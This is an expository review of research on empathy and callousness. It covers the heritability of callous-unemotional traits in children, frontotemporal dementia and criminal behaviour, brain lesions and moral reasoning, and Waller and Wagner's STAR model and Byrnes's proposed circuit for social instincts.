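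Ten of the 14 most useful measures were about parents' emotional sensitivity, such as how warmly they responded or how detached they seemed, and nine came from the first three years. Eight per cent is not much, but the prediction spanned a long period, and some of the parents' behaviour was filmed for only ten minutes. Most of the parents were biological parents, so shared genes could account for some or all of the prediction.

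### Why high heritability doesn't make parenting irrelevant

Heritability describes differences between children in the conditions they grow up in, so it cannot tell us what would happen if those conditions changed. Suppose half of all children inherit a risk that adds 8 points to their CU score, but only if their parents rarely praise them, and one family in ten gives enough praise to prevent this. Genes alone would then account for 82% of the differences between children's scores. Yet if every family gave that much praise, the inherited risk would not raise any child's score.

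Real children don't fit this pattern so neatly, but the adoption results show it. Tomlinson's earlier twin analysis also found that callous-unemotional (CU) traits were less heritable when parents were warm and involved.

High heritability can also include the effects of parenting. If a child's inherited temperament leads parents to be harsh, and this makes the child more callous, a twin study counts the result as genetic. The same cycle can occur in adoptive families. In the adoption study, harsh parenting and callous behaviour each predicted an increase in the other between 27 and 54 months.

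A small effect of shared environment doesn't rule out parenting either. In a twin study, "shared" environment means the environmental influences that make twins in the same home more alike. Parents often treat their children differently, and the same treatment can affect two children in different ways. Both differences count as individual environment.

### Faces, eye contact and laughter

If some children are born less drawn to other people, signs of this might appear in infancy. *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy* (Bedford, Pickles and colleagues, 2015) tested 213 babies at about five weeks. An examiner moved first her own face and then a red ball across each baby's view, and rated how well the baby followed each one. Babies who followed the face less well than the ball had more callous-unemotional (CU) traits at two and a half (p = 0.001). General alertness did not explain this, since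 how well babies followed the face and ball on average did not predict their CU traits.

At five weeks, babies still follow faces with the early reflex that Morton and Johnson described, so the result suggests that this reflex may be weaker in some children who later seem callous. The link was modest. A difference of one standard deviation in face preference went with a difference in CU traits about half as large as the average gap between boys and girls. In separate analyses of each sex, the link was significant only in girls, but its strength did not differ reliably between girls and boys.

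A second study, *The role of infants' mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition* (Bedford, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), measured how much six-month-olds looked at their mothers during play. Unlike in the first study, looking did not by itself predict callous behaviour, which was measured at age seven. Babies who looked at their mothers less were later more callous only if their mothers were also insensitive. This could be a chance result, but it fits the adoption findings, in which inherited risk also mattered less when parenting was good. The second study is not directly comparable with the first, because six-month-olds no longer look at their mothers by newborn reflex.

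By school age, the differences are easier to see. Mark Dadds and colleagues watched 92 children aged 5 to 16 with their parents. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* reports that boys with high callous-unemotional (CU) traits made less eye contact with both parents, and that children who made less eye contact were worse at recognising fear. The boys' mothers looked at them as much as other mothers looked at their sons, but their fathers looked at them less than other fathers did. Some of the fathers may have had the same tendency as their sons, or stopped trying to make eye contact with them.

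Dadds suggested that a child who rarely looks at a loving parent's eyes misses much of what the parent offers. Such a child could grow up in a warm home and still get too little practice noticing feelings. But not every study finds reduced attention to eyes. *Impaired Social Attention and Cognitive Empathy in a Paediatric Sample of Children* cites one in which children with disruptive behaviour looked at eyes as much as typical children did, though not all disruptive children are callous.

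Callousness may also affect how children respond to other people's pleasure. In *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy* (2017), O'Nions, Lima and colleagues played recordings of laughter to boys aged 11 to 16 in a brain scanner. Afterwards, the boys rated on a seven-point scale how much each sound made them want to join in or feel the emotion.

| | Number of boys | Wish to join in with genuine laughter |
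|---|---|---|
| Typical boys | 31 | 4.15 |
| Disruptive, low CU traits | 30 | 3.54 |
| Disruptive, high CU traits | 32 | 3.26 |

The boys with high CU traits wanted to join in with laughter less than typical boys did, and part of their insula responded more weakly to it. They were about as good as the others at telling real laughter from posed laughter, so they seem to have understood it but found it less contagious. This resembles knowing what others feel without being moved by it. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* also found weaker responses to laughter in adults with psychopathy, but in areas that control movement rather than in the insula.

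If callous children are less affected by shared amusement as well as distress, they lack more than an inhibition against violence. They may find closeness less rewarding, which would give them fewer reasons to be kind. But disruptive boys with high and low CU traits did not differ significantly in how contagious they found laughter, so the study can't show that a weak response is specific to callousness. By early adolescence, it could also result from years of poor relationships.

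### Treatment

The standard treatment for serious conduct problems in young children is parent training, which teaches parents to praise good behaviour, set clear rules and respond consistently when a child breaks them. The training is meant to interrupt a common cycle in which a child demands something, the parent refuses, the child screams and the parent gives in. This cycle teaches the child that screaming works and the parent that giving in stops it.

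Children with CU traits improve with treatment. A meta-analysis that Paz and colleagues cite found that they have more severe conduct problems than other children both before and after treatment. They may still benefit as much. A child whose conduct-problem score falls from 30 to 20 has improved as much as one whose score falls from 20 to 10, but may still be getting into fights. Treatments that include parent training also reduce CU traits, though the effect explains only about 1% of the differences between children.

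Many parent training programmes focus mostly on reducing harsh and inconsistent discipline, which may be the wrong focus for these children. Facci, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Parenting and Children's Conduct Problems*, surveyed Italian mothers of children aged three to five. When they controlled for conduct problems, they found that CU traits were linked to a lack of warmth and praise but not to punishment. The mothers described both themselves and their children at a single time, so the survey can't show what caused what, but its finding about warmth is consistent with the genetic studies.

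Newer programmes teach parents to be warmer, to rely more on rewards and to help a child recognise and talk about emotions. Facci and colleagues report that these programmes get better results with callous children. In one trial that Tomlinson and colleagues describe, however, anxious children with CU traits improved faster than calm ones during adapted parent training but lost their gains more quickly afterwards. Anxious children may also need help with their anxiety, or with whatever at home is causing it.

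A trial described by Hyde and colleagues is direct evidence that children with a high inherited risk of conduct problems can benefit from a change in upbringing. It tested a parenting programme called the Family Check-Up and tracked conduct problems from age 2 to 14. Among children with many genetic variants associated with such problems, those whose families received the programme were more likely to have few problems throughout. The programme made no difference to children at low genetic risk. The trial did not measure callousness.

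### From an inherited bias to callousness

Callousness fits poorly with one of Carruthers's standards for innateness, which is that a trait should develop reliably across very different upbringings. Among the adopted toddlers, similar inherited risk led to different outcomes depending on how their adoptive parents treated them. Many children's callous-unemotional (CU) traits also rise or fall between preschool and adolescence.

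Children probably inherit simpler traits that can develop into callousness, such as fearlessness, little interest in closeness or, as Blair supposed, a weak reaction to crying. A fearless girl doesn't mind being told off, so her parents may shout more, which gives her less reason to want to please them. If they instead notice and reward her kindness, she can learn to care about people without relying on fear. With the same fearlessness, she might then become a bold child with plenty of friends.

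This account applies best to the primary variant. Anxious children may become callous with less inherited bias if enough goes wrong in their lives. The account also depends heavily on the adopted children, whose good start might not last. Following them into adulthood would show whether the praise they received as toddlers still makes a difference once they have left home.

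## Losing empathy and social conduct in adulthood: frontotemporal dementia

In behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), people who learned as children to care about others can stop caring in middle age, as brain cells die in the frontal and temporal lobes. Unlike callous children, who may never have learned much concern for others, these patients have practised it for decades. The disease therefore provides evidence about whether kindness, once learned, can sustain itself.

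### A change of character

*Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues, 2015) describes a 59-year-old woman whose behaviour had been changing for two years. She enjoyed visiting a private property and went there every day, despite warnings of prosecution, until she was arrested for trespassing. She also liked emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce on the road.

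An international group of experts published the current diagnostic criteria in 2011. The criteria list six core features, and a patient with at least three of them has "possible" bvFTD. A "probable" diagnosis also requires trouble managing everyday life and typical changes on a brain scan. In *Fourteen years later*, Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025) counted the features in 110 Australian patients with probable bvFTD, whose symptoms had begun at age 58 on average.

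| Core feature | Example | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Losing interest in hobbies or grandchildren | 89% |
| Loss of sympathy or empathy | Reacting inappropriately to a relative's serious illness | 83% |
| Disinhibition | Telling crude jokes without embarrassment | 81% |
| Changed eating | Craving sweets, bingeing | 81% |
| Compulsive or repetitive behaviour | Repeating the same movement or ritual | 53% |
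| Poor planning and self-control on tests, with memory and spatial skills mostly spared | Struggling to switch between two tasks | 15% |

According to *How to differentiate behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia from primary psychiatric disorders*, disinhibition in bvFTD can include standing too close to people and being overfamiliar with strangers. S.M. and many people with Williams syndrome are also overfamiliar with strangers, but people with bvFTD become so after decades of ordinary reserve.

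The criteria do not always identify the right disease. Pathologists examined the brains of 27 of Piguet's patients after death and found Alzheimer's disease in eight, rather than the kinds of damage that usually cause bvFTD. Loss of empathy is itself one of the criteria, so what else patients have lost, and what they have kept, is more informative.

### Breaking rules they still know

Liljegren and colleagues searched the records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco memory clinic for words such as "arrest", "theft" and "trespass". They counted behaviour that began during the illness and either broke the law or could have led to legal trouble.

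| | bvFTD (171 patients) | Alzheimer's disease (545 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any criminal behaviour | 37.4% | 7.7% |
| Criminal behaviour as a first symptom | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Reported to the police | 19.9% | 5.1% |
| Violence or threats | 6.4% | 2.0% |

A doctor who suspects bvFTD may be more likely to ask about shoplifting and record the answer, which would exaggerate the difference. But a Swedish study in which pathologists confirmed the diagnoses after death found a similar gap. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* gives the study's figures as 42% for frontotemporal dementia and 14.9% for Alzheimer's disease.

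The two groups also seem to offend for different reasons. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease took a pie from a shop without paying. She had returned an earlier pie, and the shop had told her she could exchange it another day. She was confused about the facts, whereas the woman with bvFTD kept going back even after hearing that she would be prosecuted.

*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies and found an average rate of criminal behaviour of 53% in bvFTD. That figure is uncertain because the studies defined criminal behaviour differently and only six reported on bvFTD separately. Most of the offences were minor, and most of the patients had no criminal record. In Finnish police registers, people with frontotemporal dementia offended more than the general population in the four years before diagnosis, but no more than the general population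 afterwards. The difference probably disappeared because families supervised them more closely and took away the car keys, and apathy may have left some of them less inclined to do anything. Their concern for others is unlikely to have recovered.

Many patients still know the rules they break. Mario Mendez and colleagues reported that more than half of 28 patients with bvFTD had committed antisocial acts. When interviewed, these patients knew the acts were wrong and claimed to feel remorse, but showed little concern about the consequences. In another study, Mendez's team found that patients with frontotemporal dementia could still judge ordinary acts as right or wrong. But they were more willing than other people to say they would push a man to his death to save five others, which most people find repugnant.

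This can put patients at a disadvantage in court. Liljegren and colleagues point out that the traditional US insanity defence requires that defendants did not understand that their act was wrong. A patient who can explain why stealing is wrong may fail that test, even if the disease caused the theft.

### Where the damage begins

The areas that seem to matter most for the social symptoms are the anterior insula, the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the right temporal lobe. The anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, helps motivate a person to act. The front of the right temporal lobe helps store what a person knows about people and things. *Clinical characteristics and neuropsychiatric profiles of young-onset dementia* (2026) links loss of empathy mainly to right-sided damage in all of these areas except the cingulate.

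Some of the evidence comes from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard empathy questionnaire. Its 28 items fall into four groups, covering concern for others, taking their perspective, imagining oneself into stories, and distress at others' suffering. Patients with bvFTD are often poor judges of their own behaviour, so researchers ask a relative to answer. As *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* explains, relatives can fill it in twice, once for the patient now and once for the patient before the illness. Researchers can then compare the two sets of answers, though a grieving relative may remember the patient as kinder than they were.

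In 2006, Katherine Rankin and colleagues compared relatives' answers with brain scans of 123 patients with various degenerative diseases. *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking* reports that those with bvFTD had lost both cognitive and emotional empathy. Among them, patients who had lost more tissue in a small area low in the middle of the right frontal lobe had lower total scores. In semantic dementia, a related disease that starts in the temporal lobes, lower scores were linked instead to tissue loss at the tip of the right temporal lobe. Similar losses of empathy can therefore come from damage in different places.

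### Von Economo neurons

The anterior insula and anterior cingulate contain unusual cells called von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, with long fibres. William Seeley and colleagues found that frontotemporal dementia destroys many of them early, while neighbouring cells are still mostly intact. *Selective vulnerability of von Economo neurons in frontotemporal dementia* (Nitrini, 2008) compares this with Alzheimer's disease, which also begins in particular groups of cells.

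Santillo, Nilsson and Englund (2013), in *von Economo neurones are selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia*, confirmed the loss of von Economo neurons by counting cells in the brains of 21 people who had died with bvFTD. In the 13 with the least advanced damage, the ratio of von Economo neurons to surrounding cells was 53% lower than normal.

It is tempting to conclude that these are the cells that make people considerate. Several findings make this doubtful:

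- Nobody knows exactly what they do. *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex* notes that they attracted interest as a possible contributor to human self-awareness, but macaques have them too.
- They are rare. *The pathogenesis of cingulate atrophy in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's* puts them at 1% to 2% of the neurons in their layer of the anterior cingulate, so losing them can't account for how much that area shrinks. Researchers have also reported a loss of these cells in ordinary Alzheimer's disease, in which social behaviour usually holds up until late.
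- Other cells die as well. Gami-Patel, van Dijken and colleagues (2019) studied 16 people with an inherited form of bvFTD and found that von Economo neurons belong to a larger vulnerable population, which includes some ordinary-looking neighbours.
- Similar behaviour can occur without the selective loss. Some people with Alzheimer's disease behave much like people with bvFTD, but Singleton, Pijnenburg and colleagues (2022) did not find that their von Economo neurons were especially affected.

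The early loss of these cells is useful evidence of where bvFTD starts, but much weaker evidence that they produce empathy. The behaviour probably depends on the wider circuit they belong to.

### Losing the meaning or the motivation

Suppose a man watches television while his wife cries beside him. He may no longer recognise that crying means she is sad, or he may recognise it but feel no wish to do anything about it. His wife would see the same behaviour in either case.

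People with semantic dementia (also called semantic-variant primary progressive aphasia) gradually lose the meaning of words, and often of objects and faces. Liljegren and colleagues found criminal behaviour in 27% of 89 such patients. One man, who had trouble recognising objects and faces, drove through a stop sign and then kept driving for two miles with a highway patrol officer behind him. He may no longer have understood what the patrol car meant, or he may not have cared.

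Researchers tried to separate the two kinds of loss in 231 patients with five degenerative diseases, including 58 with bvFTD and 42 with semantic dementia. Relatives rated how sensitive each patient was to other people's expressions and how much concern they showed. The researchers used the overlap between the two ratings to estimate how far patients shared others' feelings, and the rest of the concern rating to estimate their motivation to help. Sharing feelings depended mostly on the temporal lobes, amygdala and insula. Motivation to help depended more on areas involved in reward, such as the nucleus accumbens in the striatum.

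This supports the distinction, but only indirectly, because each disease damages several brain areas together. Relatives may also struggle to rate sensitivity and concern separately, since a patient who doesn't respond to a sad face may seem not to have noticed it.

Treatments have so far targeted motivation more than meaning. EMJ's *Intranasal Oxytocin Shows Promise for Apathy in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2025) reports that, in a trial with 94 participants, oxytocin nasal spray every third day reduced apathy scores by a modest 1.32 points compared with a placebo.

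### Could apathy and disinhibition explain the change?

Perhaps bvFTD doesn't affect empathy in particular. An apathetic man might fail to comfort his wife because he no longer starts anything, and a disinhibited one might insult her because he says whatever comes into his head. If so, we would learn little about social drives from the disease.

Apathy alone can't explain the loss of sympathy. *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* compares 22 patients with bvFTD and 17 who had both frontotemporal dementia and a form of motor neurone disease. Nearly everyone in both groups was apathetic, but 91% of the first group had lost sympathy for others, compared with 53% of the second.

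Only eight of Piguet's 110 patients were disinhibited and lacked empathy without also being apathetic. The rarity of this combination is no evidence that apathy causes the loss of empathy, because only 12 patients were free of apathy. Eight out of 12 is 67%, which is what we would expect if the three features were unrelated (0.83 × 0.81 = 0.67). This is not a clean test of whether they are unrelated, since patients without apathy needed three of the other five features to be diagnosed at all, which raises the percentage.

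Disinhibition is harder to dismiss as an explanation, but it doesn't account for indifference. In the comparison of the two dementia groups, 86% of people with bvFTD were impulsive, compared with 41% of the others, a difference similar to the one in sympathy. Disinhibition also explains crude jokes and petty theft well. But being upset by a crying child takes no self-restraint, and someone who lost their restraint but still felt sympathy should hug people and burst into tears too readily.

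General problems with thinking probably contribute too. In a study by Paul Eslinger and colleagues, patients' scores for taking others' perspective were related to their mental flexibility, so some of the loss of cognitive empathy may result from less flexible thinking.

Apathy and disinhibition probably explain much of patients' behavior, especially their crimes, but the loss of concern for others seems to be partly separate. The evidence for this would be stronger if it relied less on relatives, who see what patients do but have to guess what they feel. Measuring patients' bodily reactions to someone else's distress would help, because reactions such as sweating don't require them to start or restrain an action.

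### Lesions and criminal behaviour

Strokes, tumours and injuries can also make a law-abiding adult antisocial, which neurologists call acquired sociopathy. The damage can be in different parts of the brain. In 2018, Ryan Darby and colleagues studied 17 published cases in which criminal behaviour began after a brain lesion, to see whether the damaged places had something in common. For each lesion, they used scans of healthy people at rest to find which other regions normally become more or less active at the same times as the damaged spot. Such regions are probably connected to it.

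Vanderbilt Health's *Network mapping provides insights into moral decision making* reports that all 17 lesion sites were connected to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. Sixteen were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens. The map was nearly the same for another 23 cases in which it was less clear that the lesion came before the crimes.

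These are largely the areas that bvFTD damages. However, the network did not include regions that researchers associate with empathy or cognitive control, though labels such as "empathy region" are rough. If the map is right, neither a loss of empathy nor a general loss of self-control fully explains acquired criminality. A failure to weigh the value of different actions may matter more.

Darby's method can't show how dangerous such lesions are. Only a small fraction of people with damage in any of these places commit crimes. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre adds that doctors tend to publish a case only when a lesion seems to have changed someone's behaviour, so many patients with similar damage who commit no crimes never appear in journals.

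In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026), a study of patients who had become aggressive after a brain injury, 25 of the 30 patients with reported crimes had lesions connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But so did 22 patients with no reported crimes.

### Frontal damage in infancy and adulthood

Children usually recover from brain injuries better than adults do. Even a child who loses the whole left side of the cortex can learn to speak reasonably well. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to be an exception.

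In 1999, researchers at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose frontal lobes had been damaged before they were 16 months old. One had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months and seemed to recover within days. At three, she hardly responded to punishment. By adolescence, she was stealing, lying and attacking people, and she never expressed remorse. The other patient had a brain tumour removed at three months. He grew up to commit petty thefts, threaten people and neglect his own child. Both patients had normal intelligence, attentive parents and siblings who behaved normally.

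The same team had studied more than 25 people whose frontal damage occurred in adulthood. Those patients made poor decisions and often behaved inappropriately, but they generally did not steal or attack people, and they harmed themselves more often than others. Both kinds of patient did badly in a gambling game, choosing cards that paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Healthy players begin to sweat before a risky choice, but neither kind of patient did.

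When the researchers described a social problem in words, patients injured as adults could usually say what a person ought to do, but the two injured in infancy could not. Those two reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They may never have acquired the social knowledge that the other patients had but failed to use.

Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a larger but still small group. *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (Ulu, 2014) lists eight people whose ventromedial damage occurred at age 16 or earlier, nine with early damage elsewhere, six whose ventromedial damage occurred in adulthood, and 12 healthy people. The participants answered yes or no to 50 scenarios, some of which offered a selfish benefit for breaking a moral rule, such as by lying on a tax return.

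People with early ventromedial damage accepted selfish acts more often than every other group. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014), people injured before the age of five accepted them most often, followed by those injured at school age. People injured as adults rejected selfish acts about as often as healthy people. This trend with age would be expected if children need this area to learn that hurting others is bad, but no longer need it once they have learned. However, the trend comes from dividing eight people into smaller groups, so two or three unusual people could have produced it.

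The early group usually approved of lying to protect other people from harm, as the comparison groups did, so they were not indifferent to others in every scenario. They may value other people's welfare but give it too little weight when it conflicts with their own interests.

Early damage might also do more harm because it disturbs uninjured areas. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain need signals from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to develop normally. That would fit Karmiloff-Smith's argument about small early differences.

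The patients injured in infancy resembled people with psychopathy in their lack of remorse, but their aggression was impulsive, and their attempts to hide what they had done were almost childlike. Their cases are better evidence of how frontal damage can impair moral learning than of what usually causes psychopathy.

### Does learned kindness sustain itself?

People with bvFTD can become callous even after 50 years of being kind, which suggests that kindness depends on continued support from the brain even when it is a long-standing habit. This doesn't show which part of that support has failed.

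One possibility is that the disease destroys what the patient has learned about other people but leaves the innate social drives intact. It begins in the cortex, which stores much of that knowledge, whereas Byrnes places the drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The drives would then no longer receive the information that normally triggers them. A patient might see his wife crying, for example, and feel no concern because he doesn't recognise that she is upset.

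Another possibility is that learned concern needs regular reinforcement. Someone who lost all hunger might keep visiting a favourite noodle shop for a while, then gradually stop. Similarly, someone who no longer felt anything when others suffered might keep up kind habits for months or years before gradually losing them.

Cases of stable brain lesions suggest that some learned concern for others can last. Adults with ventromedial damage mostly still reject selfish acts, at least in hypothetical cases, and S.M. apparently still cares about others decades after losing her amygdalae. BvFTD damages more of the brain than either kind of lesion, which may be why it changes people's conduct more.

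We can't tell these possibilities apart by observing the disease, because it spreads slowly and any of them would produce a gradual loss of kindness. Planned surgery on the frontal lobes would provide a better test. Relatives could rate a patient's concern for others before the operation, and again a month, a year and five years later. An immediate drop would suggest that the removed tissue had been producing or guiding concern, while a slow decline would suggest that it had been maintaining a learned habit.

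## Models of how the components fit together

Fear of other people, fondness for them and concern for them can vary separately, but probably also affect one another. Three accounts describe how. The psychologists Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner explain why some children become callous, Steven Byrnes proposes a brain circuit that produces concern for others, and Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn to share one another's feelings.

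### Low fear and little pleasure in closeness

Waller and Wagner proposed in 2019 that callousness develops when a child is insensitive to threat and also gets little pleasure from closeness. They call this the STAR model, for Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward. A fearless child learns less from an angry voice or a punishment about which behaviour does harm. A child who doesn't much enjoy affection has fewer warm exchanges in which to learn to care about people. Having only one of these traits should be less serious. A fearless girl who adores her father, for example, still has a reason not to upset him.

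Researchers measure these traits with a questionnaire for parents, and Boston University (2024) gives sample items. Needing comfort during thunderstorms counts as sensitivity to non-social threat, and liking to be picked up and swung around counts as physical affiliation. For social threat, one item is whether the child can tell from a parent's tone of voice that the parent is angry. A child could notice the anger without being troubled by it, so the item may measure perception as much as fear.

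Low social fear doesn't seem to be enough to make a child callous. Williams syndrome combines low social fear with an unusually strong liking for people, and most children with the syndrome seem warm. S.M. also seems to care about others despite her fearlessness.

| | Enjoys closeness | Gets little from closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Low social fear | Williams syndrome, S.M. | Callousness, according to the model |
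| Ordinary or high social fear | Most children | Some autistic people |

The comparison isn't perfect. People with Williams syndrome often have strong non-social fears, and the STAR model counts punishment as a non-social threat, so children with the syndrome may learn from punishment in the usual way. Their kindness could also be partly a way of getting close to people.

The model fits the autistic group less well. In *Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, parents rated these traits in 92 autistic adolescents, and 51% of the adolescents scored above a cut-off meant to pick out the top 6%. Only eight of these 47 also had conduct problems. Some may have scored highly because they show little emotion rather than because they don't care, which would fit the earlier finding that autistic boys cared about victims as much as other boys did. But adolescents with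 higher scores were worse at recognizing fear, though not at working out what people think, so some may have the same emotional difficulty as other callous children.

### Direct tests of the STAR model

Large questionnaire studies support the model. Domínguez-Álvarez, Romero and colleagues (2021), in *A Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Test of the Low Sensitivity to Threat*, collected parents' and teachers' ratings of 2,467 Spanish preschoolers. Fearlessness and low affiliation were each associated with more callous-unemotional traits, and their combination had an effect beyond their separate ones. None of these effects extended to grandiosity or impulsiveness.

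*Evaluating the sensitivity to threat and affiliative reward (STAR) model* (Paz, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in data on 11,878 Americans aged 9 to 12. But children who were more sensitive to threat had more conduct problems, so low fear seems to be linked to callousness rather than to bad behaviour in general.

When one parent rates everything, some of the link may come from overlapping questions, since a child who rarely shows affection will probably also look unemotional. Broussard, Vogel and colleagues (2026), including Waller and Wagner, avoided this in *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* by having researchers observe the children's temperament. They used 39 measures of 978 children from poor rural areas, taken between the ages of six months and four years. In one task, an experimenter put on four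 increasingly frightening masks. The researchers then tested how well a program could predict the callous traits that caregivers reported when the children were seven.

It explained only 2% of the differences between children. Four of the ten most useful measures concerned affiliation, such as how happy the child seemed during a visit, and none concerned fear. The best predictor was giving up easily on tasks at age four, which may reflect ADHD. When the researchers combined the measures into broad scores, low affiliation was linked to callous traits but not to conduct problems or ADHD.

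A stranger in a mask is new as well as frightening, and the model may apply better to angry faces or punishment. The ratings were also brief, and some didn't separate the two traits clearly, since a baby who ignores a visitor may be uninterested or scared. Even so, low affiliation now has better support than low fear, and neither predicts much over several years. *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* describes the STAR model as an explanation of primary callous traits, so the model's poor fit for anxious, callous children isn't surprising.

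### Byrnes's circuit

The STAR model describes which children are at risk, but not how another person's distress becomes unpleasant to watch. Byrnes tries to explain this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It is hard to explain because everything a person knows about other people is learned, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity in the cortex will represent "Xiu is upset" in a particular person's brain. Yet innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem somehow have to react to that pattern.

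Byrnes proposes that they do so as follows:

1. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, touch or a human way of walking. They switch on a signal that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.
2. The brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the flag, and those thoughts can then switch it on by themselves. A person can therefore react to a friend who is absent, just as people get nervous on hearing that there is a spider behind them.
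3. The detectors also draw attention to the person, which drives out whatever daydream was in progress.
4. For a fraction of a second, the flag turns attention away from the state of one's own body. Concepts of feelings, such as stress or pleasure, can still become active in the cortex, but they are now the ones that fit the other person.
5. A learned predictor converts these concepts into a simple signal of pleasure or displeasure. It learned to do this from one's own feelings, but while the flag is on, the hypothalamus responds to the signal as the other person's feeling.
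6. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad.
7. A brief jump in arousal determines how strongly. It depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person.

An employee with a bullying boss can therefore have two reactions when the boss walks in. One predictor has learned what usually happens after she appears, and makes the employee tense. Another registers that the boss is in a good mood.

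Byrnes gives no equation, but a simplified version of the circuit is a product:

reward = flag × apparent feeling × friend-or-enemy setting × arousal

Suppose the flag is 0 or 1, feelings run from −10 to 10, the friend-or-enemy setting from −1 to 1, and arousal from 0 to 1. The table shows the result when different people are upset, with an apparent feeling of −6.

| Who is upset | Calculation | Reward |
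|---|---|---|
| A close friend | 1 × −6 × 1 × 1 | −6 |
| A friendly neighbour | 1 × −6 × 1 × 0.5 | −3 |
| A hated rival | 1 × −6 × −0.5 × 1 | +3 |
| A close friend who doesn't register as a person at that moment | 0 × −6 × 1 × 1 | 0 |

The real circuit would be more complicated. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, which a product can't represent. He also expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that suppress each other, like those for hunger and fullness, so switching from one to the other might change the kind of reaction as well as its sign.

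Because the terms multiply, sympathy disappears if any of them falls to zero. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that this gives people a perverse incentive. A friend's suffering is unpleasant, and people can end that feeling by helping, but also by looking away, deciding the friend is unimportant or finding a reason to be angry with them. He thinks people often keep paying attention partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

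Callousness could likewise have several causes. If people with psychopathy overlook whatever is irrelevant to their goals, the flag may rarely come on. Byrnes suspects that the main problem is low arousal, which would weaken sympathy but not hunger. This fits the evidence that people with psychopathy sweat less than others when they see something threatening. But low arousal doesn't easily explain why offenders' brain responses became almost normal when they were told to empathise, unless trying to empathise also raised their arousal.

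Williams syndrome is harder to explain with this circuit. Eye contact and angry faces produce less bodily arousal in people with the syndrome than in others, which should make them less sympathetic, yet they are more sympathetic. Perhaps they see nearly everyone as a friend, and this makes up for the weaker arousal. This explanation is less convincing because no one has measured their arousal while they were comforting a person in pain.

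### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Other person is thinking of something else | Other person is thinking of oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to feel good about oneself |
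| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks approval needs no extra machinery to detect whom a feeling is about. The circuit is most active when something sets off its detectors strongly, such as eye contact or a person turning round to say hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. If a boy's mother turns to him and smiles at his drawing, her pleasure is rewarding, and he learns to want her to be pleased with him. If he instead notices her laughing on the phone, he learns to like her being happy.

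How much a person cares about admiration relative to other people's welfare should depend on which events set off their circuit. Someone with fairly low arousal might react only to strong signals such as eye contact, and end up caring more about admiration. Byrnes predicts that this is more common among extraverts and thrill-seekers, but he hasn't checked.

He explains autism by the reverse pattern. In his account, many autistic people have an arousal system that reacts too easily. It is set off by a voice in the distance or a person at the edge of their vision, and that person is usually thinking about something else. Eye contact is so overwhelming that they avoid it. They therefore get plenty of practice at sympathy but little at enjoying approval. This would explain why autistic boys cared about victims but autistic adults gave no more to charity when someone was watching. The high callousness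 ratings of autistic adolescents fit his account less well.

Byrnes acknowledges that his model is speculative. He is confident that the brain has innate detectors and learned predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure of the particular circuit for compassion and spite. Nobody has found the flag or the friend-or-enemy neurons, and he accepts that there could be several circuits instead of one. He used to think people crave approval most from those they admire, but now thinks the craving depends on how much seems to be at stake, so praise from a boss one only mildly likes can matter a great deal.

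Byrnes cites some support from an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He notes, however, that the rats may simply have found a happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require them to understand another rat's feelings through their own.

### People who have never felt pain

If people read others' feelings using predictors trained on their own feelings, someone who has never felt pain should have trouble reading other people's pain. A few people are born unable to feel pain. One of them, Paul, broke his own fingers as a boy because his parents wouldn't give him a snack before dinner. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, he says he finds it hard to show empathy for someone who is hurt.

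In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied people born unable to feel pain. These patients rated the pain in descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and they saw pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched videos of painful events that hid the victim's reaction, their pain ratings were lower and more variable than other people's, and they were less upset. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, a link that Danziger's team did not find in the comparison group.

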